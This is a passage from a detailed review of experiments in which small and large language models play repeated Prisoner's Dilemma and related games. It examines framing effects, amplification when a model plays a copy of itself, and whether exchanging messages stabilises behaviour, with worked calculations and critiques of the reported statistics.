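Pal and colleagues next told the models how likely the game was to stop after each round. In theory, a higher chance of stopping makes cooperation harder to sustain, and Gemini and GPT-5 responded broadly as expected. As the chance rose from 1% to 50%, the number of times Gemini opened with cooperation fell from 49 out of 50 to 10, and the number of times GPT-5 cooperated after exploiting its partner fell from 43 to 9. Claude played Forgiver at every value, and Llama switched to grim trigger once the prompt mentioned any chance of stopping.

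Claude's consistency is a weakness here. A partner who always defects against Forgiver earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in the second, when Forgiver retaliates. Forgiver then cooperates again, and the cycle repeats. The defector averages 3 points a round, the same as with steady cooperation, so defecting gains nothing in an endless game. But if the game may stop, the defector benefits from receiving the 5 before the 1. With a 50% chance of stopping after each round, constant defection against Forgiver earns an expected total of 7.33 points, compared with 6 for steady cooperation. Against grim trigger, a partner still gains nothing by defecting at that chance of stopping, but with these payoffs would gain at any higher chance.

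In another test, two cooperators earned 10 points each, a lone cooperator earned nothing, and defecting always earned *x* points more than cooperating. As *x* rose from 1 to 9, the number of times Gemini cooperated in the first round fell from 46 out of 50 to 5. GPT-5 became less forgiving after mutual defection. Claude again kept to Forgiver. A player who always defects averages 5 + *x* points against Forgiver, so exploiting it earns more than cooperating with it whenever *x* is above 5. Even at *x* = 9, when mutual cooperation earned only one point more than mutual defection, all five models always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation.

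Adding a single sentence to the prompt had larger effects. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost every time, while "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate in every situation. These sentences change the player's goal, so a change in behaviour is reasonable. "Maximize your own number of points" is a better test of framing, because the prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. It still reduced first-round cooperation from 50 out of 50 to none for Claude and GPT-4o, and from 41 to none for Gemini, while GPT-5 and Llama cooperated every time. Defecting at once is also a poor way to earn points from partners who would otherwise have kept cooperating, as all five models did without the extra sentence.

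Pal and colleagues calculated the results of 15 tournaments among the inferred strategies, and Claude's strategy won 12. Most of the other strategies were also cooperative, so these wins do not contradict the finding that a constant defector could exploit Forgiver.

### When the partner is another model

Small differences in wording can matter much more when the partner reacts. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent had a persona that told it to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and stay competitive. The persona was written as prose, a bulleted list or a table. Each agent played against four fixed strategies (tit-for-tat, random choice, always cooperate and always defect) and, separately, against a copy of itself with the same persona.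 There were 30 runs per condition.

The amplification score compares the effect of a change in wording in the two settings:

A = S(model) − S(fixed)

S(model) is the absolute change in the cooperation rate when two copies of the model play each other. S(fixed) is the absolute change against each fixed strategy, averaged over the four strategies. A positive score means that the change in wording had a larger effect when the model played a copy of itself.

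For example, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0% with the list, so S(model) is 0.752. Against the fixed strategies, the same change in wording changed the cooperation rate by an average of 0.271. The score is therefore 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481. The list also lowered each agent's payoff by 1.48 points a round, about half the payoff for mutual cooperation.

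A simple model shows how interaction between agents could enlarge an effect this much. Suppose a new wording raises an agent's chance of defecting without provocation from 1% to 10% in each round. Against a partner who always cooperates, the agent's cooperation falls from 99% to 90%. If two such agents play each other, and a defection by either makes both defect from then on, giving both the new wording lowers their average cooperation over ten rounds from about 91% to 42%.

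Interaction can also hide an effect. Two wordings may lead an agent to treat defectors very differently, but the difference never appears if neither agent ever defects. This may be why GPT-5.2 gave the opposite result when Ye and colleagues compared the prose and table versions. The table below gives all the effects in percentage points. Each cell gives the average effect against fixed strategies, then the effect between two copies of the model, with the score in brackets.

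| Model | Prose compared with list | Prose compared with table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 → 75 (+48) | 59 → 1 (−58) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 → 78 (+46) | 43 → 14 (−29) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 → 36 (+29) | 7 → 36 (+29) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 → 1 (−9) | 6 → 8 (+2) |

In the comparison between prose and list, which Ye and colleagues emphasise, interaction enlarged the effect for three of the four models, but their full results are more mixed. They also tested different descriptions of the game and different layouts of its history, which gives 12 comparisons for each model and 48 in total. Playing against another copy significantly enlarged the effect in 9 comparisons, significantly shrank it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24. Ten of the 15 reductions came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the results were not corrected for the number of comparisons, two or three of the significant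 ones could be due to chance.

The personas were not perfectly matched either. "Stay strategic and competitive" is a separate instruction in the list, whereas competitiveness appears in the prose only at the end of a longer sentence. This difference in emphasis cannot fully explain GPT-5.2's behavior, because the table contained the same phrase and two copies of the model still cooperated in 97% of rounds. Unreadable answers may also have caused errors, because the program recorded a defection whenever an answer was still unreadable after one retry.

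The score also does not isolate the effect of having a partner who reacts. Ye and colleagues changed one player's persona when the opponent was a fixed strategy, but changed both players' personas when two copies played each other. Some of the larger effect may come from changing two personas instead of one. Changing only one copy's persona would separate these explanations.

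## Messages in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the repeated games described so far, an agent could learn about its partner only from past moves. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, let agents exchange a sentence before every move and measured whether this made their behaviour more stable. They prioritised stability over cooperation and payoffs because, they argue, a designer can correct agents that settle into a consistent pattern, even a bad one, but not agents that behave unpredictably.

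### One sentence before each move

The experiment used four models that anyone can download, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 3 7B, IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Pairs of agents running the same model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma at temperature 0.8 in one of six framings: neutral, business, environment, social, team and international relations. For each of the 24 combinations of model and framing, Lorè and Heydari ran 100 pairs with messages and 100 without, or 4,800 pairs in all.

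As in Lorè and colleagues' design, the prompts gave the payoffs but not the name of the game or the number of rounds. In the games with messages, the instructions added that agents should treat their partner's statements with caution. In the games without messages, agents saw only the record of earlier play.

Lorè and Heydari chose the Prisoner's Dilemma because repeated play has so many possible equilibria that nothing pushes the agents towards any one of them. They chose small models partly because these are cheap to run in large numbers and partly because they expected erratic play, which would make the test demanding. But success with erratic models does not show that messages would help steadier ones. The five larger models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated in every round without messages when told that the game would last at least ten rounds. Lorè and Heydari accept that their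 result may not extend to models of 70 billion parameters or more.

### How trajectory RMSE works

The study measures stability by trajectory RMSE, which takes five steps to calculate and test:

1. **Average.** For each round, find the share of the 200 agents in a condition that cooperated. This gives ten numbers.
2. **Smooth.** Draw a curve through the ten numbers with LOWESS (locally weighted scatterplot smoothing). At each round, this method fits a short line to the nearest 40% of the data, here four rounds, and gives closer rounds more weight.
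3. **Measure the distance.** Square the gap between the average and the curve in each round, take the mean of the ten squares, and take its square root.
4. **Compare.** Subtract the RMSE with messages from the RMSE without. A positive difference means that behaviour was more stable with messages.
5. **Resample.** Draw 100 dyads at random from each condition, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. Do this 10,000 times. The result counts as significant if the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero.

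The last step draws whole dyads because two agents who react to each other are not independent observations.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 200 agents cooperate in the first round, defect in the second, and continue to alternate together. The averages are then 100%, 0%, 100% and so on. Lorè and Heydari do not name their software, so this example assumes statsmodels, a Python statistics library, which gives the furthest of the four rounds a weight of zero. In the middle of the game, the curve therefore depends on the round itself, with a weight of 1, and its two neighbours, with a weight of 0.67 each. In a round with full cooperation, the curve is at 1/(1 + 0.67 + 0.67), or 43%, which is 57 percentage points below the average. In the next round it is 57 points above the average. At the two ends of the game it is off by about 24 points.

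These gaps give an RMSE of 0.523. The library then refits the curve with less weight on rounds far from it, which gives 0.5236. No other sequence of averages gives a higher value on the first fit. With ten rounds and Lorè and Heydari's settings, the measure effectively stops at about 0.52, although they describe it as running from 0 to 1. A value of 0.4 is therefore very high.

If each of the 200 agents tossed a fair coin in every round, the RMSE would be only about 0.02, even though their individual moves would be unpredictable.

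### More stable in 17 of 24 cells

Behaviour was significantly more stable with messages in 17 of the 24 cells and significantly less stable in none. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests. The table averages the published RMSE values over the six framings.

| Model | RMSE without messages | RMSE with messages | Framings with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.273 | 0.017 | 5 of 6 |
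| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.281 | 0.041 | 6 of 6 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.045 | 0.023 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.026 | 3 of 6 |

The largest change was for Qwen in the business framing, where RMSE fell from 0.408 to 0.005. A cooperation rate that swung between 89% and 11% from one round to the next would produce an RMSE of 0.408, while 0.005 means that the average followed an almost perfectly smooth path. Qwen changed least in the team framing, where its RMSE was only 0.043 even without messages.

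Size does not explain the differences between models, since Qwen and Falcon both have about 7 billion parameters. Lorè and Heydari conclude that the most volatile models gain the most from messages. This is partly because a model with a low RMSE has less room to improve: one that starts at 0.045 cannot fall by more than that. But Qwen and Granite also improved more in relative terms (94% and 85%) than Falcon and Gemma (48% and 42%).

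Falcon and Gemma may not have been as stable as Lorè and Heydari suggest. The two models' average RMSE without messages was only about twice what coin tosses would produce. Lorè and colleagues later counted individual moves and found that, without messages, Falcon and Gemma agents changed action about half the time in this game.

The published tables also contain no cooperation rates or payoffs. Qwen's 0.005 would be the same whether nearly all its agents cooperated throughout or nearly all defected throughout, so the change could have helped or harmed the agents.

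### A regular cycle, not noise

Lorè and Heydari describe the instability as noise and stochastic drift. To check how much of it came from random sampling, they repeated the experiment at temperature 0. If sampling were the cause, the instability should have disappeared.

It increased for Qwen and Granite. Without messages, RMSE was 0.5236 in 11 of their 12 cells, which is exactly the value for agents that all alternate in step. Other patterns seem unlikely to produce it so often. Two agents with the same model and nearly identical prompts would naturally make the same move, and at temperature 0 all 100 pairs would repeat it. Lorè and colleagues later confirmed from individual moves that most Qwen and Granite agents without messages also alternate at temperature 0.8.

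The same arithmetic helps to interpret the other values. Here is what a few simple patterns would give if all 100 dyads played identically:

| What the two agents do | Trajectory RMSE |
|---|---|
| Both repeat one action throughout | 0 |
| They alternate out of step | 0 |
| One makes a single different move, in the first or last round | 0.0491 |
| One changes its action for good in mid-game | 0.0640 |
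| Both make a single different move, in the same first or last round | 0.0981 |
| Both alternate in step | 0.5236 |

The last row includes the refitting, and the others use the first fit. A match suggests what the agents did but does not prove it, because more complicated patterns might produce the same numbers.

With messages, the cycle disappeared in all 11 cells. Lorè and Heydari write that RMSE fell to 0 for Qwen and Granite in every framing, but their table has two exceptions, 0.0981 for Qwen in the business framing and 0.0640 for Granite in the environment framing. Both values match simple patterns listed above. They probably reflect a single different move by each agent for Qwen and one lasting change by one agent for Granite, so the mistake in the text hardly affects the conclusion.

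The cycle matters more for what "stability" means. Perfect alternation is predictable, so by Lorè and Heydari's argument for focusing on stability, a designer could correct it as easily as constant defection. With messages, the agents stopped alternating. Some randomness was probably present at temperature 0.8, where Qwen's and Granite's values were mostly below the maximum, but trajectory RMSE cannot separate it from the cycle.

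The experiment does not show that the content of the messages stopped the alternation, because agents with messages also had longer instructions, wrote an extra sentence in each round and read another. Lorè and colleagues raise the possibility that silent agents alternated because they tended to avoid repeating their last answer, which appeared in the prompt as a single letter. Writing a sentence between two answers might interrupt that tendency, whatever the sentence said. This is why a placebo condition, in which agents receive irrelevant text, matters. Lorè and Heydari did not include one, though the later study did.

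### The exceptions in the social framing

At temperature 0, Falcon and Gemma agents that played without messages had an RMSE of 0 in every framing. With messages, RMSE stayed at 0 in five framings but rose in the social framing to 0.428 for Falcon and 0.049 for Gemma.

Lorè and Heydari attribute both increases to a "semantic conflict" between the social story, which suggests cooperation, and the payoffs, which favour defection. On this account, the messages make the conflict explicit, and the model switches between two lines of reasoning.

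The explanation could fit Falcon, whose average must have gone up and down through most of the game to produce such a high RMSE, but it does not fit Gemma. Gemma's RMSE of 0.0491 results when one of the two agents makes a different move in the first or last round and nothing else changes. That would be one of the twenty actions in a game, too small a change to be the "sharp spike in instability" that Lorè and Heydari describe for both models.

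Each of these results also rests on effectively one game. At temperature 0 the 100 runs in a cell were identical, so the confidence intervals have no width and any change counts as statistically significant. More runs would add no information. Finding out whether Falcon's reaction was general or specific to one wording would require a different version of the prompt.

The other results give this explanation little support. At temperature 0.8, with the same social story and game, Gemma was significantly more stable with messages (its RMSE fell from 0.098 to 0.032). Falcon's RMSE rose from 0.014 to 0.031, but not significantly. Qwen and Granite faced the same conflict at temperature 0 and stopped alternating when they could exchange messages.

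A direct test would keep the friendly story but change the payoffs so that cooperation dominates. Messages should then not destabilise play, because the story and the payoffs no longer conflict. Lorè and colleagues later ran both games at temperature 0.8 and found the opposite pattern. Messages destabilised Falcon and Gemma in the social framing of Harmony, where the story and the payoffs both favour cooperation, but destabilised no model in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A semantic conflict may still have played a part in Falcon's behaviour at temperature 0, but neither study shows that it did.

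### Rewording the prompt and shortening the message

Lorè and Heydari repeated the main experiment with two other versions of the prompt. One changed only a few words, and the other, which they call "robust", changed much of the wording but kept the content and logic. In another experiment, agents could send only one word instead of a sentence. The table counts the cells in each experiment, and for temperature 0 it counts any change at all.

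| Experiment | More stable with messages | Less stable | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| A few words changed | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Robust prompt | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| One-word messages | 13 | 0 | 11 |
| Temperature 0 | 11 | 2 | 11 |

Granite was more stable with messages in all six framings under all three prompts. Qwen was more stable in five framings under the first two prompts and in four under the robust one. The results for Falcon and Gemma depended more on the prompt's wording. Falcon's stability improved significantly in the business, environment and international relations framings under the original prompt, but only in the neutral framing under the robust one.

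Messages significantly increased instability in only one case, Gemma in the team framing under the robust prompt, where RMSE rose from 0.064 without messages to 0.138 with them. Lorè and Heydari call the effect modest, though the value more than doubled. They suggest a mismatch between the new wording and the way Gemma interprets cooperative situations, but they do not test this explanation. Under the other two prompts, messages made no significant difference for Gemma in the team framing. The result shows that a stabilising treatment can have the opposite effect when the prompt is reworded, but it does not identify which words were responsible.

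Rewording the prompt could also reduce instability without any messages. Silent Qwen agents had an average RMSE of 0.132 under the robust prompt, about half of the 0.273 under the original prompt. In the business framing, the RMSE fell from 0.408 to 0.126. Rewording alone could therefore achieve much of the improvement in Qwen agents' stability, although adding messages lowered the RMSE further, to 0.003.

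One-word messages worked less well than full sentences for Qwen, whose average RMSE was 0.106 with one-word messages and 0.017 with sentences. In the neutral framing, one-word messages reduced Qwen's RMSE only from 0.432 to 0.273. For Granite, the difference between the two message types was small (0.048 versus 0.041). Falcon's RMSE did not change significantly in any framing, and in five of the six it was slightly higher with one-word messages than with no messages.

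Comparisons between these two experiments are rough, however, because their results differed even in games without messages, where the permitted message length should have no effect. In those games, Qwen's RMSE in the social framing was 0.115 in the main experiment and 0.309 in the one-word experiment, and Granite's in the international relations framing was 0.189 and 0.382. Either something else in the set-up changed, or results vary more between batches of runs than the reported intervals imply. Comparisons within each experiment are safer, provided that its games with and without messages used the same set-up.

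### Networks of fifty agents

In the last set of experiments, Lorè and Heydari placed 50 agents in a network, where each agent played a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with every neighbour. Each agent listed its actions towards all its neighbours in one answer. It could choose a different action for each neighbour but had to send them all the same message. All the games used the neutral framing.

The networks had three shapes. In the random graphs, any two agents had a 10% chance of being linked, so each agent had about five neighbours on average. In the power-law graphs, every agent had at least four neighbours and a few hubs had many more. In the core–periphery graphs, ten agents formed a densely linked core, and the other forty had only a few links each.

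The table shows how far RMSE fell when agents could send messages, first for full sentences and then for single words. A negative number means messages made behaviour less stable, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

| Model | Random | Power-law | Core–periphery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.000, −0.024* | 0.002, −0.017 | 0.003, −0.052 |
| Falcon | 0.015*, 0.014* | 0.002, 0.004 | 0.013*, 0.011* |
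| Granite | 0.014*, 0.026 | 0.006, −0.008 | 0.011, −0.008 |
| Gemma | 0.000, −0.011* | 0.001*, −0.023* | 0.020, 0.004 |

Full sentences significantly increased stability in four of the twelve combinations and significantly reduced it in none. Single words increased it in two, both with Falcon, and reduced it in three: Qwen and Gemma in the random graphs and Gemma in the power-law graphs.

These effects are much smaller than those in pairs. In the neutral framing, full sentences reduced Qwen's RMSE by 0.317 when two agents played alone, but barely reduced it in any network. Lorè and Heydari suggest that more communication is not enough to steady some models in a complex environment. But an agent in a network can cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another in the same round, and these choices partly cancel out when averaged. Qwen's RMSE may therefore have been too low before any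 messages were sent for them to reduce it much. Readers cannot check this because the published table gives only the changes in RMSE.

The statistical evidence is also weaker for networks than for pairs. Each model was tested on only ten networks of each shape, and resampling so few gives a poor estimate of how much the results would vary in new networks. Lorè and Heydari did not correct for multiple comparisons because they used a single framing. But four models, three shapes and two message lengths make 24 comparisons, about one of which would be expected to be significant by chance. Gemma's gain of 0.001 in the power-law graphs is too small to matter even if it is real.

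Lorè and Heydari propose that single words do harm because one word carries too little meaning to interpret, especially without a sentence around it, and so adds noise instead of helping agents coordinate. They conclude that silence may be better than very short messages when agents cannot send longer ones.

One word was enough in pairs, where it stabilised 13 cells and destabilised none, and for Falcon in two of the three network shapes. If short messages do harm, the harm must therefore depend on the model and on something about networks. A Qwen agent with five neighbours receives five separate words, none written specifically for it, and these may be harder to use than one word from a single partner. But agents also sent full sentences to all their neighbours at once, with no detectable harm.

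Lorè and Heydari compared single words and sentences with silence but not with each other, so a significant result for words and a non-significant one for sentences does not establish that the two differ. Further experiments could vary message length within the same networks and replace some of the agents' words with random ones. If short messages act as noise, a random word should do as much harm as the word an agent chose. There is also some evidence that brief exchanges help groups. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) suggest that simple communication protocols may help agents coordinate more reliably than training on a sequence of games. Three of the twelve combinations showed harmful effects and two showed helpful ones, so the advice to prefer silence is premature for networks, and the results in pairs contradict it.

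## Messages across four repeated games

Messages might steady agents only in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent's own interest conflicts with what is best for both. Lorè and colleagues tested the same four small models in all four games, including Harmony, which has no such conflict. They used the same six framings and temperature of 0.8. For each of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 100 pairs of agents played ten rounds with messages and 100 without, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

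The table gives the points an agent earned in a round. A is the cooperative action in every game.

| Game | Both play A | Agent plays A, partner B | Agent plays B, partner A | Both play B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In this version of Harmony, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 1 point while its partner gets 3, so even an agent that cared only about beating its partner would have no reason to defect. With the payoff order that Lorè and Heydari used in 2023, the defector got 5 points and its partner got 3.

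The instructions limited each message to one sentence of about eight or nine words and prohibited agents from revealing which action they would choose. An agent that obeyed could write about mutual benefit but could not promise to play A. This ruled out the most direct use of cheap talk in Snowdrift, agreeing on who gives way.

### Counting each agent's changes

The switching rate, S, is the share of transitions between adjacent rounds at which an agent changes its action. Each agent has nine transitions in a ten-round game, so each dyad contributes 18 transitions to the calculation.

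S depends on how often an agent plays A and on how each choice relates to the one before. Let *p* be the share of rounds in which the agent plays A, and let ρ be the correlation between its actions in adjacent rounds. ρ is 0 if the choices are independent, positive if the agent tends to repeat itself and negative if it tends to change. If these tendencies stay constant over the game, the formula for S follows in three steps:

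1. The chance of playing A twice in a row is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the chance for independent choices, and the second adjusts it for the correlation.
2. The chance of playing A and then B is *p* minus that amount, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ).
3. Changes from B to A are equally common, so S = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ).

The table shows what the formula gives for some simple kinds of agent.

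| How the agent chooses | *p* | ρ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin every round | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Picks A independently 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Picks A independently 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Plays long runs of A and long runs of B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Alternates every round | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

If each choice is independent of the last, S equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.5. A higher average means that agents tend to switch from their previous choice. A single agent could exceed 0.5 by luck, but an agent tossing a fair coin has a 1 in 512 chance of switching on all nine transitions. About nine in 4,800 such agents would do so, whereas 91.5% of the 4,800 Qwen agents without messages switched on all nine.

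An S below 0.5 does not by itself show how an agent is choosing. The agents in the third and fourth rows have almost the same S, although one nearly always plays A and the other plays A only half the time.

### Where the two measures disagree

If half of the agents alternate between A and B starting with A, and the other half start with B, S is 1 but trajectory RMSE, the measure Lorè and Heydari used in February, is 0.

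The two studies overlap in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they used the same models and framings. Trajectory RMSE detected a stabilising effect in 17 of 24 cells, and S detected one in 21. S found effects in five cells that RMSE had missed:

- Qwen in the team framing
- Falcon in the neutral and social framings
- Gemma in the environment and international relations framings

Gemma showed no significant effect in the social framing when measured with S, although it did with RMSE. S can detect smaller effects partly because it uses 1,800 individual transitions for each condition instead of ten averages.

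The most interesting disagreement is the case of Qwen in the team framing, because its RMSE was already low without messages. Either agents alternating out of step with one another or agents that were fairly steady from the start could produce that result. Lorè and colleagues report only the direction of the effect for each framing, so their results do not show which happened.

### From 64% to 19%

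Averaged over all 96 cells, agents changed their action in 63.8% of transitions without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages made behaviour significantly more stable in 71 cells and significantly less stable in five. Lorè and colleagues corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%, so about four of the 76 could be due to chance.

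The analysis excluded 39 dyads with unusable output, mostly answers in which the program could not find an A or a B. Including these dyads changed none of the 96 classifications.

The table gives the switching rate without messages, then with them.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Harmony | Average fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% → 13.1% | 99.5% → 12.6% | 93.3% → 10.1% | 99.8% → 9.3% | 83.2 |
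| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% → 23.6% | 98.5% → 19.1% | 80.5% → 14.7% | 92.7% → 15.5% | 73.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% → 21.5% | 53.8% → 25.8% | 16.7% → 11.5% | 13.4% → 11.0% | 14.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% → 35.5% | 42.5% → 30.3% | 25.1% → 24.6% | 27.9% → 24.1% | 8.3 |
| Average fall in points | 45.8 | 51.6 | 38.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| Cells more stable | 21 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 71 of 96 |

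Messages reduced switching in every game, so their effect does not depend on a conflict of interest. The largest single reduction was Qwen's in Harmony, the game with no such conflict.

The fall in the overall average switching rate mostly reflects Qwen and Granite, which together account for 87% of it. Both alternated almost perfectly without messages, and both became more stable with messages in all 24 of their cells. For Gemma and Falcon alone, the average rate fell from about 34% to 23%, a drop of 11 points, compared with 45 points across all four models.

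Qwen's switching rate, S, fell to 11% because its agents stopped alternating and also settled on one action. If they had stopped alternating but still played A half the time, independently from round to round, S would have fallen to about 50%. With messages, they played A in 92% of rounds, and independent choices at that rate would give an S of about 14%. Most of the further drop from 50% to 11% therefore reflects a strong preference for A, and the agents need not have been following a plan from one round to the next.

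Qwen and Granite became slightly less predictable with messages, even though S fell. Without messages, always guessing that a Qwen agent would change its action would have been right 94% of the time. With messages, the best simple guess is that the agent will repeat its action, and this would have been right 89% of the time. For Granite, the two figures are 92% and 82%.

Messages did make Gemma and Falcon agents easier to predict. Guessing that an agent would repeat its last action would have been right 68% of the time for Gemma without messages and 83% with them. For Falcon, the figures were 63% and 71%. Switching fell less in these two models, but they provide better evidence that messages can make behaviour more reliable.

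### The five reversals

The effect on Gemma and Falcon was also less consistent. Messages increased stability in 23 of their 48 cells, reduced it in five and made no significant difference in 20. The table groups these cells by framing, with eight cells per framing.

| Framing | More stable | Less stable | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Business | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Environment | 5 | 0 | 3 |
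| International relations | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Social | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Team | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Falcon became less stable in the social framings of Snowdrift and Harmony. Gemma became less stable in the social and team framings of the Stag Hunt and in the social framing of Harmony. All five changes remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

Four of the five reductions in stability occurred in the Stag Hunt and Harmony, where these models were already fairly steady. Without messages, Gemma agents changed their action in only 17% of transitions in the Stag Hunt and 13% in Harmony. Messages therefore had little room to improve stability, though this does not explain why they reduced it.

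The warning about messages may have contributed. Only agents that could exchange messages read that their partner might not follow through and that they should judge its statements critically. This adds little to the business framing, which already describes rival firms, but in the social framing it means distrusting a close friend. The warning cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Falcon became more stable in the social framing of the Prisoner's Dilemma despite it. Running the social and team framings without the warning would test whether it had an effect.

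### What the agents settled on

Agents switched less and mostly settled on A rather than on steady defection. The table averages results across the four models and six framings, again listing the result without messages first.

| Game | Rounds in which an agent played A | Both played A | Both played B | Points per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% → 82% | 42% → 72% | 25% → 8% | 2.34 → 2.74 |
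| Snowdrift | 62% → 84% | 48% → 75% | 25% → 6% | 2.25 → 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 71% → 89% | 56% → 83% | 15% → 4% | 3.38 → 4.37 |
| Harmony | 70% → 90% | 58% → 83% | 17% → 4% | 3.40 → 4.43 |

If the agents always cooperated, each would earn 3 points a round in the first two games and 5 in the other two. Agents actually earned 87% to 94% of those amounts with messages and 68% to 78% without.

Most of this gain came because Qwen and Granite stopped alternating. Qwen's payoff in Harmony almost doubled, from 2.37 to 4.68 points a round. Gemma and Falcon gained less than 0.15 points in every game. In the Stag Hunt, messages had no detectable effect on Falcon's switching rate or payoff.

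Two copies of the same model can earn higher payoffs without either playing well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen agents with messages cooperated (played A) in 91% of rounds and earned 2.87 points a round. If an agent kept cooperating at that rate without retaliating, a partner who always defected would earn about 4.6 points a round. The experiment included no such partner, so it does not show whether Qwen would defend itself.

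Messages did not lead agents to take turns, either. In Snowdrift, the share of rounds in which exactly one agent cooperated fell from 27% to 18%. This did no harm, because taking turns earns the same 3 points a round as steady mutual cooperation. But agents also seem to neglect turn-taking when it would help. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models negotiated over repeated rounds, and the best joint result often required one of them to accept less. Taking turns was a natural way to share the larger reward, but it went to a different model from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time.

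Some of the shift towards A may reflect the order of the options rather than cooperation. A was the cooperative action in every game and always came first in the instruction to choose. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), Llama 3 8B tended to choose A when the prompt listed it before B. If messages strengthened a similar habit in these models, the results would show more cooperation, more stability and higher payoffs even if the agents ignored the game.

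Some of the results fit this suspicion. With messages, Qwen played A in 91% of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives the individual a higher payoff, and in 94% in Harmony, where cooperating does. Without messages, Gemma agents played A about 21 percentage points more often in the Stag Hunt and Harmony than in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. With messages, that gap shrank to 11 points. Play with messages was therefore more stable but responded less to game structure. The payoffs still had some influence, though, because a pure preference for A would have produced no gap.

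### Why two models alternated

The alternation without messages is hard to explain as strategy. In Harmony, both agents changed their action on all nine transitions between rounds in 591 of 600 Qwen dyads and 498 of 600 Granite dyads. In most of these dyads (73% for Qwen and 59% for Granite), the agents chose the same action as each other in every round. They each earned 5 points in one round and 0 in the next, averaging 2.5 points per round instead of 5.

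Alternating can match steady cooperation only in Snowdrift, and only if the agents take opposite turns. Among the dyads that alternated perfectly in Snowdrift, just 12% of Qwen's and 20% of Granite's took opposite turns. The agents in the other dyads were not copying each other, because two tit-for-tat players can never alternate in step. A simple preference for one letter doesn't explain the alternation either, because it would have produced constant play.

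The remaining explanation is Lorè and colleagues' suggestion that the models avoid repeating their last answer. This habit would apply equally to either letter, in any game, whatever the partner did. It could also produce in-step play without coordination. If each agent opened with the same letter 94% of the time and then alternated regardless of its partner, about 89% of pairs would be in step, close to the 88% observed for Qwen in Snowdrift. If writing a sentence between moves interrupts the habit, the dramatic results for Qwen and Granite might have little to do with communication between players.

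People have a milder form of the same habit. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) cites many experiments in which people asked to produce random sequences alternated too often and avoided long runs. Models trained on human writing may have learned some of this. But nobody asked the agents for a random sequence, and they alternated almost perfectly, which is much more than people do.

The software might also have discouraged repetition directly. Lorè and colleagues ran the models with Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* describes a "repeat penalty", which makes tokens less likely if they appeared recently, by default within the last 64 tokens. The penalty is now off by default, but Lorè and colleagues did not set it or keep a complete record of their software, so its value during their runs is unknown.

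Even if the penalty was on, it is an unlikely cause. If it counted only the current answer, a one-letter answer would give it nothing to penalize. If it also counted the prompt, it would probably affect both letters, because the instruction just before each choice mentions A and B three times each. All four models also ran in the same software, yet silent Gemma agents changed their action in only 13% of transitions in Harmony.

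A tendency built into the models is more plausible, but a fixed rule against repeating an action does not fit all the results either. Among silent Granite agents, 93% changed their action on every transition in Snowdrift and 66% did so in the Stag Hunt, so the game must have affected the tendency. In February, Lorè and Heydari also found in-step alternation at temperature 0 for Qwen in every framing except team. Avoiding repetition is still the best available explanation of the basic pattern, because no sensible strategy produces it in Harmony.

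Testing this explanation requires changing how the prompt presents the previous round, which Lorè and colleagues did not do. Each prompt included "You chose" followed by the letter of the agent's previous choice, and the agent's earlier one-letter answers also remained in the conversation. The researchers kept the labels A and B, the order of the options and the order of the payoff lines the same throughout.

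One test would be to remove the agent's old answers from the prompt and describe earlier rounds only by the points earned. If silent agents then stopped alternating, the earlier pattern would have come from the prompt's format. Another test would be to assign the two letters to the actions at random in every round. An agent that was only avoiding its last letter would then change its action about half the time, so S would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.5, whereas S would stay close to 1 for an agent that was alternating between cooperation and defection.

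## Which part of a message changes behaviour

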